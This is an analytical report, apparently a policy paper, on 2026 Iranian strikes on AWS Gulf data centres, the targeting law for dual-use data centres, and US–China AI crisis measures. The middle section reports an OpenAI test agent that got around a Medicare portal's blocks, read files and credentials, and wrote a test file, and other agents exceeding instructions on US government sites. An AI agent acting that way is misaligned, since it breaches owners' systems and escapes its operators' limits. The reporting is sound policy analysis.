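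AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. This design relies on zones rarely failing together, which is a reasonable expectation for equipment faults such as a broken generator but not for wartime attacks. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

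On 15 September AWS gave up trying to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved. AWS continued work on the other two UAE zones and promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027. Amazon was still struggling with the repairs in late October, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026).

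Iranian-aligned media have made the damage sound wider than it was. ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, which relays the Iranian news agency Tasnim, claims that the attacks completely halted OpenAI's planned five-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad stoppage in more than $100 billion of Gulf construction, but reported that the UAE was considering spreading the Abu Dhabi project over several sites.

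### Iran's reasons and later threats

The Revolutionary Guards, the ideological arm of Iran's military, claimed responsibility. Fars reported that the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Intercept (2026) gave the purpose as highlighting that role, which makes more sense because a drone strike would reveal little about what a data centre's computers do. The odd wording in Fars may be partly a translation problem.

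According to Abuwasel, Iranian state media called the sites legitimate targets because the US military used AI systems on AWS, such as Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Lawfare describes a stronger claim, that the military had hosted such systems in the data centres that Iran attacked. The military could have used these systems on AWS without hosting any of them in the buildings that the drones hit.

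The threats then spread to other companies. On 11 March Tasnim published a list of 29 sites across the region, including some tied to Microsoft, Google and Palantir, according to the newsletter Memorandum. On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies as "legitimate targets" for their suspected support of American intelligence, communications and AI, according to Asia Society. The 18 included American companies and G42, an Emirati company. In early April a military spokesman released a video that threatened the Abu Dhabi campus by name.

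The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but were fighting again in July. On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States did not immediately comment, according to *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026). ICT Business reports that European satellite images support the Guards' claims, showing damage at two sites in Bahrain, one of which hosts AWS equipment. If the missiles hit their target, they hit part of an AWS region that had been offline since April.

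On 18 October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority". He told governments, funds and firms in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI companies "aiding invasions or killing children". He then added: "Assist them and face our enforcement" (ABNA, *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*). Gooya News' *قالیباف به کشورهای خلیج فارس* (2026) notes that he named no company and did not explain what the enforcement would be.

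### Whether American military work ran at the damaged sites

The general part of Iran's claim has a factual basis. Amazon is one of four companies that supply the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and there is evidence of varying quality that American forces used Claude in the war. Accounts differ on how they accessed it. Georgia Tech says queries usually go to a secure AWS cloud for secret government data, while *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a newsletter article, mentions only an unclassified version on AWS. The military may well have used both.

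Nobody has publicly connected any of this with the buildings in the UAE or Bahrain. American rules require cloud contractors to keep the government's data inside the United States, unless it is held on Pentagon premises or an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt knew of no such exception for the Gulf sites. Amazon also has cloud regions that only the Pentagon may use, but does not publish their locations.

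A military might also run an AI system abroad without storing its records there. Klonowska and Schmitt consider this more likely than storage, if the data centres had any military use, because computers close to the fighting respond faster. But speed matters much more for steering a drone than for summarising a report. An officer who waits several seconds for a language model's answer would hardly notice the fraction of a second a signal takes to cross an ocean.

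The data centres may also have had a military connection through the Gulf states' own forces. Governments in the region often require contractors, including defence contractors, to keep data inside the country, so some defence-related records may well have been stored there. This connection would be different from the American use of Claude that Iranian media described, and it too is unproven.

Iran's suspicion was still not absurd. Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI model there, until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. Before the press found out, an observer would have had little reason to link a data centre in the Netherlands to a war in Gaza.

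A company's contract, however, reveals little about any one of its buildings. AWS has more than 900 data centres. Suppose that 30 of 900 did American military work, and that an attacker knew nothing else. The chance that a given building was among them would be about 3%. Now suppose that sites in the Gulf were ten times as common among the 30 as among the other 870. The chance for a Gulf site would rise to:

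(30 × 10) / (30 × 10 + 870) = 300 / 1,170 ≈ 26%

The 30 and the factor of ten are invented. Iranian intelligence may have known much more than this, but if so, Iran has not published it.

### Belief, pretext or pressure

Iran's leaders may have believed that the sites helped American forces. The Guards gave a military reason from the start and kept to it. According to NDTV, they later said they had destroyed an "intelligence data centre" that played a major role in completing information for the American army. Attacking Amazon is also consistent with that belief, since Amazon hosted Claude. But Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, which Microsoft denied, and the Guards never offered evidence about a particular building. Their consistency shows that they found the military argument useful, whether or not they believed it.

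The argument may instead have been a pretext. Iran also attacked Gulf energy installations and other civilian infrastructure, and it did not need a theory about AI to do so. Its justification also changed. According to Capacity, the Guards presented the July attack as a response to an American assault on Darkhovin, an Iranian nuclear site under construction. A government can retaliate for an attack on a civilian site by hitting another one without believing that its target is military. The choice of target in July is also slight evidence against sincere belief, because disabling a region that was already offline would have done little to hinder American forces. But the Guards might not have known it was offline, or might have thought that the Americans were using equipment there that ordinary customers could not see.

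A third possibility is that Iran wanted to punish Gulf governments for their ties to Washington. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that the strikes fit an effort to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defences and imposing economic costs. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* adds that those states had chosen America over China as their AI partner. The October threat is the most direct evidence, since Ghalibaf addressed governments and investors and told them what to withhold. But it came more than seven months after the first strikes, so Iranian leaders may have made this a policy only after noticing how much the damage worried investors.

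These motives can coexist. A planner might have thought that an AWS site probably helped the Americans and also preferred it as a target because its loss would embarrass the Emirates. Pressure best explains the October threat. The public record does not establish the motives for the March strikes, and only Iranian targeting files or credible testimony from inside the Guards could do so. The case is therefore a possible but unproven example of misperception.

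### The law on objects with civilian and military uses

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the modern rules on targeting, but customary law binds them to much the same rules. Armed forces may not attack civilian objects, which are all objects that are not military objectives. To count as a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

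A data centre's present and planned uses matter most. One that processes military intelligence or runs a targeting system would easily pass the first part of the test, but one that holds park rangers' personnel records would not. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough, and past work does not count. When The Intercept asked about a large Amazon site in Indiana whose chips had helped to build Claude, Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said Iran could lawfully target it only if it was still contributing, for example by training a model for current military operations.

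The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian. The law sets no percentage. The acceptable level of doubt depends partly on the target's value and the harm a mistake would do, much like the earlier rule for when an attack makes sense. But a state that applied only that rule, with a wartime threshold of 20%, would attack a site it thought 26% likely to be military, while a commander who followed the legal presumption would need better information first. The presumption is also why the word "identify" matters. An attack meant to discover whether a building is military is unlawful even if the building turns out to be military.

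If an army uses part of a data centre, the dominant view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. The attacker must still judge whether the attack is proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and their property is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to limit that harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must weigh the loss of civilian servers in a shared data centre. Suppose a missile would destroy a building with 100 racks of servers, five of which serve an army and 95 a hospital and several banks. The United States and Israel regard the building as one indivisible target, so the loss of the 95 racks does not weigh against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the loss does weigh against it. Under both views, the attacker has to consider foreseeable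 injuries, including the deaths of patients if they would die because the hospital lost its systems, but not mere inconvenience, such as a customer's trouble reaching a bank account.

If the army keeps copies of its data in four other buildings, destroying one building gains the attacker little, so the same civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. The attacker would have to know about the copies to judge this correctly. Where feasible, it might also have to use a cyber operation to cut off the army's access, or hit only the part of the building that held the military servers.

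Klonowska and Schmitt concluded that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites or almost certain to use them. Otherwise, they found too little public information for a definitive judgment. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, went further and called the attacks likely war crimes. They saw no sign of military use, and argued that even if there had been some, an attack that could not separate military servers from civilian ones might well be indiscriminate. Much of the disagreement is about how to treat missing evidence. Moffet and Travers treated the lack of public evidence for Iran's claim as a reason to condemn the strikes, while Klonowska and Schmitt allowed that Iran might have private information. The presumption of civilian status favours Moffet and Travers's view until Iran produces such information.

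Other legal opinions cover the same range. In *Bombing Clouds* (2026), ICT4Peace considers the case for attacking a data centre serious if the site materially supports military planning or targeting. SMEX, a digital-rights group from the region, holds that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. Defending states also have duties, including separating military from civilian computing where feasible.

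The owners of a damaged site are unlikely to get compensation from the attacker. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the United States cut telegraph cables belonging to a British company. The company's licence obliged it to carry Spanish government messages, and in 1923 a tribunal refused its claim for damages. Abuwasel expects Amazon's customers and other private claimants to fare no better.

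### Ambiguity in a war already under way

Uncertainty about Amazon's sites helped to widen the range of targets that the two sides attacked or threatened to attack, though it did not start the war, which was a day old when the drones arrived. If the commercial cloud had had no military customers, Iran could still have bombed data centres, as it bombed other civilian infrastructure, but it would have found it harder to present 18 technology companies as participants in the war.

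Both sides may have widened their choice of targets. On 5 March American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Moffet and Travers describe this as a response to the Amazon strikes, but the two forces had already been bombing Iran for days and might have chosen those buildings anyway. Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge whether the Tehran strikes were lawful.

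None of Acton's mechanisms is visible in this case. The American military has not disclosed any effect of the attacks on its operations, and nobody has reported that commanders lost a planning system or struck sooner because they feared losing one. The renewed fighting in July had other causes.

The ambiguity was useful to Iran even if its leaders were not confused. To refute the claim about Claude, the United States would have had to reveal where it actually ran its military systems, which would have shown Iran what to attack instead. Amazon could not easily settle the matter either. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves". Accusations like this will probably recur, whether or not the accuser believes them, because they are easy to make and hard to disprove.

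Some of the sensible precautions that companies and governments are adopting against drones could make it harder for foreign analysts to tell whether a data centre is civilian or military. An Oracle executive told The National that the company was reluctant to say where its new Gulf sites were, for fear of attack. The UAE has considered underground and blast-resistant buildings for its AI project, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Hardened silos helped American analysts to recognise Soviet missiles during the Cold War, and a foreign analyst who finds an unannounced computing site in a bunker likewise has some reason to think that it is military.

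## Commercial AI agents found inside government systems in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching websites and opening files. OpenAI also supplies the American military, so a government that finds one of the company's agents in a network may wonder whether OpenAI or the armed forces sent it. Amazon had earlier faced a similar suspicion when Iran claimed that its data centres were helping the American military, which Amazon could not easily disprove.

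### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent was an internal test version without the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the restriction and retrieved both public and non-public files.

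The dates in the table are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Other accounts put the intrusion on 18 June and its discovery on 11 August, probably because they use American time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. |
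| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing its agents' past activity, after they attacked the American technology firm Hugging Face in July. It then waited about four weeks before telling Australia, by emailing an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the company had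 not yet formally told the government.

The email said the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials such as passwords, or had kept any access. But Dinheiro Vivo later reported that the agent did read credentials. Credentials matter because someone who has them may be able to get back in after the original weakness is fixed.

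The reported number of sites also changed. Officials first said the agent had visited three other government websites and used only public information there, as BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reported. By 10 October OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The company's first account was therefore incomplete, though nothing suggests it was dishonest.

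### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September. He told Altman of his "extreme concern" and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to report it, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. He also raised the case at the United Nations General Assembly. Marles said the agent had "scaled the fence", but stressed that the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records. The ministers criticised OpenAI and did not treat the intrusion as an act of the American government.

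On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon apologised and called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with only partial information, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. At the same hearing, Anthropic said that a review of its own records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

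Both companies told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). After a separate incident, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training and testing (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). OpenAI therefore had no fixed deadline for reporting the breach, but its four-week delay was still a poor decision.

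On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, which include considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. He also promised a regulator that can impose penalties. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers tested OpenAI's account or considered other explanations. The Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

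Albanese's media release said that a "rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" government websites, but he also called the hack minor. Two weeks earlier, Australia's cybersecurity agency had called AI an "unprecedented" threat as foreign governments use it to hack networks, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Albanese's milder description partly reflects the limited damage to the portal. But Australia was also willing to believe the explanation it had from an American company, and it might have judged the same access more harshly if the agent had come from a Chinese company.

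### The American sites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes two of them. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents collected public information and posted it elsewhere online. At the Department of Education, they found keys that developers use to request government data, but gathered only public information.

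*OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, a Bulgarian report that cites the German newspaper Bild, adds a case at the Census Bureau, where agents used publicly available credentials and again obtained only public data. These cases are much weaker examples of intrusion than the Australian one. In these accounts, OpenAI does not give exact dates for the cases or say when it discovered each one.

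Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China.

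In another case, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. It said the agents appeared to come from OpenAI, which has not confirmed this. Investigators in the same country as the company could thus disagree about whose software was involved, even before asking who had given the orders.

### Buchanan on defensive intrusions

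In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma to hacking between states. He argued that a government has two reasons to enter a rival's networks even if it does not want a conflict. First, gaining useful access can take months, so a government that wants the option of a cyberattack in a future war has to start in peacetime. Second, a government that watches foreign hackers at work can learn how to recognise and stop them.

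A government that finds an intruder in its networks may not know whether the intruder came to study its hackers or to prepare an attack, and access gained for the first purpose can later be used for the second. A cautious government will therefore assume the worst and may break into the intruder's networks in return. Each side can end up with more of its rival's hackers in its systems, although both were trying to protect themselves.

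OpenAI's agent had no defensive purpose, and Buchanan was writing about governments that choose to intrude. But his argument depends on what the target can observe, and that part also applies here. An agent that reads internal files and creates a test file behaves much like a spy checking what the system contains and whether he can change it. The agent was apparently looking for figures on medicines, but someone who had only the server's records could not easily have known that.

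His argument explains why governments become suspicious of each other better than it explains why they go to war. Governments often find foreign hackers in their networks, and they usually respond by removing them, complaining or hacking back. An intrusion by a commercial agent would more likely add to existing distrust than start a crisis on its own.

### Attribution when the company supplies an army

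Attribution means working out who carried out an act and on whose orders. If a government finds an American company's agent in one of its networks, the company may have lost control of a test, as OpenAI did in June. A customer may have used the agent for a crime, as criminals did with Claude in 2025. Or an American military or intelligence agency may have sent it. In all three cases, technical evidence might identify the model without showing who gave the instructions. The Australian Federal Police expect AI to make it harder to distinguish state-sponsored activity from crime, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*.

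A military contract makes the third explanation more plausible, though a spy agency could open an ordinary account even if the company had no military customers. The contract also makes the company's denials less useful, because a foreign government may suspect that a military supplier would protect its customer. The company's records could show which account ran the agent, but the foreign government cannot inspect them.

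An invented example shows how little an apology may achieve. A rival government has found an agent in its systems, and the company says the agent got there by accident. The third column gives the rival's estimate of how likely the company would be to say this under each explanation.

| Explanation | Estimate before the statement | Chance that the company would call it an accident | Estimate after the statement |
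|---|---|---|---|
| Test gone wrong | 30% | 90% | 55% |
| Customer's crime | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| State operation | 30% | 60% | 37% |

The statement makes an accident more likely, as the company hoped, but it also raises the estimate for a state operation from 30% to 37%, because it mainly rules out a crime by a customer. An ally that started at 2% for a state operation and split the rest equally between the other two explanations would stay at about 2% after the same statement and put an accident at 88%.

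A company provides much better evidence when it reports an intrusion before the target notices, because a spy agency rarely wants its target to know. If the company would make such a report after 50% of accidents, 10% of customers' crimes and 2% of state operations, the rival's estimate of the probability that the intrusion was a state operation would fall from 30% to about 3%. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was such a report, as far as the tabled documents show. The agency began investigating the portal only after its staff had read the email.

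The delay weakened that evidence. OpenAI knew about a weakness in a foreign government's system for about four weeks before the government did. A suspicious state would ask whether the company had told the Pentagon about it in the meantime. There is no sign that it did, but only OpenAI and its military customers could say for certain.

The use of a commercial agent is also a good argument against suspecting the state. An intelligence agency that wanted to hide would be unwise to use an agent that investigators could trace to a well-known American company when it could run a modified model on its own computers or use a Chinese one. But the accidents of 2026 have made "our test went wrong" more believable, which helps companies that are telling the truth and could also help a government cover up a deliberate intrusion.

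### If the target had been a rival's military network

The breach caused no military crisis, but Australia is an American ally, so the two countries' reactions are poor evidence of how China or Russia would interpret a similar intrusion. Any claim about what would have happened if the agent had entered a Chinese military network, for example, is an inference.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia and offered to brief its security staff. A company that found its agent in a Chinese military network would probably tell the US government first, and American officials might prefer to keep the weakness secret so that they could use it. China might then discover the intrusion itself, without the voluntary disclosure that would have been the strongest evidence of an accident.

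Armed forces usually keep their sensitive networks off the public internet, so an agent researching medicines would be less likely to reach one by mistake. If it did, the target would have more reason to think that someone had planned the intrusion. An intrusion into a public military website, such as a recruitment page, would be more likely and less alarming.

The possible harm would also be greater. Australia could wait for its investigators because the portal held statistics. If the network carried warnings of a missile attack, Chinese officers might fear that the intruder could cut off those warnings, and waiting would seem much more dangerous. Acton and colleagues worried about this confusion between a spying tool and a weapon. China would probably also refuse to let an American company examine the network, even if the company needed to do so to explain what its agent had done.

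Even an honest warning might arrive too late. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, in peacetime and between allies, and Norway's letter about its rocket never reached the Russian radar crew. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it would help only if the AI company had already noticed what its agent was doing, which took OpenAI almost eight weeks in the Australian case.

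In a quiet period, a rival that found the agent would most likely remove it, protest and perhaps retaliate with an intrusion. Or it might say nothing, to avoid revealing that it had detected the agent or that its network was vulnerable. The same discovery would be more dangerous during a confrontation over Taiwan, when Chinese leaders would already be looking for signs of an American attack and would have less time to consider whether the intrusion was an accident.

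## Measures against misreading and what speaks for them

A government that fears a misreading during a confrontation over Taiwan can try to prevent the first mistake or to stop a mistake from growing. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, treats these as separate tasks. Her paper comes from unofficial US–China talks that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. One American and two Chinese participants reply to it.

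Sisson divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose a software fault (initiation) sends a drone across a border (action), where it crashes into a power station (effect), and the neighbour shoots down the next drone it sees (response). The neighbour sees the drone and the damage but not the fault, so it has to guess whether the crash was deliberate. If its response also relies on AI, that response can start the sequence again.

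Governments cannot deal with every such danger at once. Sisson considers ranking them by probability and seriousness, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. The first is hard to apply because there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants, would start with systems close to deployment while watching for newer ones that might arrive suddenly. By that standard, general-purpose models belong near the top, because armed forces already use them.

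### Separate military models and data centres

Iran justified its attacks on Amazon by pointing to the company's military customers. A government could remove that argument by giving its armed forces their own models and running them in data centers with no civilian customers. An enemy would then have less reason to mistake a bank's servers for a headquarters, and an intrusion into a commercial cloud would look less like an attack on military command.

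The best evidence for separating military and civilian systems comes from the Cold War, when American analysts could tell Soviet missiles from space rockets once the two looked different and stood in different places. But separation would not have guaranteed the safety of Amazon's sites, because Iran also bombed civilian infrastructure that had no connection with AI.

Separation also shows an enemy what to attack. A country might have 40 data centres, four of which do military work, and face an enemy with ten missiles that can each destroy one building. If the enemy cannot tell the buildings apart and picks ten at random, it will hit on average one military site and nine civilian ones. If the military sites are obvious, it can destroy all four and keep six missiles. The army would need spare sites or stronger buildings to make up for this.

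Separate models have a different drawback. Hickey considered steering development to make models less versatile in military work than in the economy. He thought limits on weapons would be more workable, because companies keep making their models more general. An army that gave up commercial models would also lose the improvements that civilian customers pay for. Small states would lose the most. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, licensing a private company's model spares them the staff, computing power and data that a national model would require.

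Rivals would also have to believe that civilian and military models are kept separate. The Belfer Center notes that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, so American analysts might doubt a Chinese promise to keep civilian models out of the military. Chinese analysts could likewise doubt an American promise, because the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

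Colin Kahl, the American who replied to Sisson, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software useful in war may be on both civilian and military networks, and outsiders also struggle to tell whether a drone or satellite carries AI. Separate data centres would help only with the first problem.

A cheaper compromise would be to separate only the work that would be most dangerous to misread, such as missile warning and targeting, and leave purchase orders on the commercial cloud. But a foreign government would still have to trust the army's account of which work it had separated.

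### Declarations and limits

States can also tell one another what they will not do, and sometimes let the other side check. Hickey proposed red lines for military competition, exchanges of information, remote monitoring, and limits on weapons. His historical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

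In his account, the treaty was possible because both governments thought these missiles were destabilising and each was confident that it could recognise the other's. Inspectors visited sites, counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched the destruction. The treaty had eliminated a whole class of weapons by the time it collapsed in 2019.

According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each one emitted. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can study the inside of a neural network, but their methods do not yet produce evidence about how it will behave that all experts would accept.

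Hickey therefore proposes that states test what models can do. One of his possible red lines is a ban on models that can copy themselves. To check compliance, he suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Governments, starting with allies, would run agreed tests on each other's models and try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

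This would work best for public models, which anyone can already test. An army would be much less willing to share results showing, for example, that its model can detect the movement of a mobile nuclear launcher. Software is also easy to change, so an inspector who tested a model on Monday could not be sure that the same model was running in the weapon on Tuesday.

Hickey expects that limits on combining models with missiles, drones and other weapons would be easier to check. But most command functions are office work. A treaty could restrict every armed drone in both countries without affecting a model that ranks targets for a staff officer.

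Declarations avoid the problem of inspection by not requiring it. The main American and Chinese example is the agreement on AI and nuclear weapons that President Biden and President Xi Jinping reached in Peru in November 2024, despite a poor start. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland earlier that year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal for limits as a trap.

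Accounts of what they agreed differ. The Los Angeles Times describes a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Kahl and Xiao Qian, the second Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua exchange, describe a narrower commitment that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the narrower version, a model could still summarise a missile warning for the president who makes that decision. Sun adds that human control is sometimes only formal approval, with little real chance to intervene.

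Both countries gave up little by making the agreement, and it showed that they could agree on something. It is weak evidence of what either army does, because a government that planned to break the promise would have had the same reasons to make it. It may be more useful as a starting point for more specific commitments. Kahl suggests a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. He also wants each side to announce exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, and to require human authorisation before using any weapon in a routine encounter at sea or in the air.

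These are confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed arms cuts. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. That seems right, especially as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. But notices of exercises help only if they reach the people watching the radar screens, and Norway's letter about its rocket did not reach them.

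### Monitoring and the secrets it reveals

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the episode to argue that a government cannot decide how much doubt to accept from instruments alone. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to find out might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

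Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips covered by the agreement, and would let the other monitor it. AI companies, cloud providers and data-centre operators would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare the records with counts of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. The agreement would aim to prevent surprise, so neither country would have to stop developing AI.

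Large training runs are promising targets for monitoring because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. But the same computers may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and an army. An inspector who checked how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which buildings were used for secret work.

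Better analysis does not remove this conflict, and Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder. Software that finds more hidden training runs can also extract more secrets from harmless records, including those a government stored years earlier. A state that fears this will hand over less information, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

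An invented example shows how quickly demands for access could grow. Suppose two countries carry out 1,000 large computing jobs a year, of which five break the agreement. A monitoring system detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted jobs. It would raise about 54 alarms a year, of which only four or five would be real. Inspectors checking every alarm would have to look into about 50 legitimate jobs, some of them military. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave about ten wrongly flagged jobs, but the system might need much more detailed data on all 1,000.

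Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors collect only what they need to judge compliance and the inspected state can verify what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile government. Daley also wants trusted experts to test claims about cheating before negotiations, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. An earlier group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for the nuclear test ban, and that pace would be far too slow for AI.

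He acknowledges that these measures would only slow the cycle. They also depend on both countries wanting an agreement. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

Even with perfect monitoring of training, inspectors would learn little about who uses a model later. Suppose the agreement requires developers to declare training runs above 100 units of computation, and a company declares a run of 500. Inspectors confirm that the company has trained a general-purpose model for its customers. A month later, an army uses one unit to adapt a copy with secret satellite images and installs it in another building. The army does not have to declare the adaptation or the use, although the model now helps to choose targets.

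Daley himself calls training computation a warning indicator, not a measure of capability. A model can gain abilities without another training run, for instance when it is given more computing power to work out an answer. To learn about military use, inspectors would need records of who sent which requests, and an army would probably guard those more closely than the model itself. Monitoring could therefore ease the fear that a rival is about to make a sudden advance, but it would do much less to help a government find out whether an enemy's military planners are using a familiar chatbot.

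### Incident channels

After an accident, the two governments need a way to discuss it before the injured side decides how to respond. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel with China for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council called them "AI incidents" a day later. Both texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the countries would share.

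The definition matters because experts already disagree about it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

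A low threshold for using the channel would give officials practice and let both sides learn what a normal message looks like before a major crisis. It would also produce more messages about minor events, and too many of these could make an important one easy to miss.

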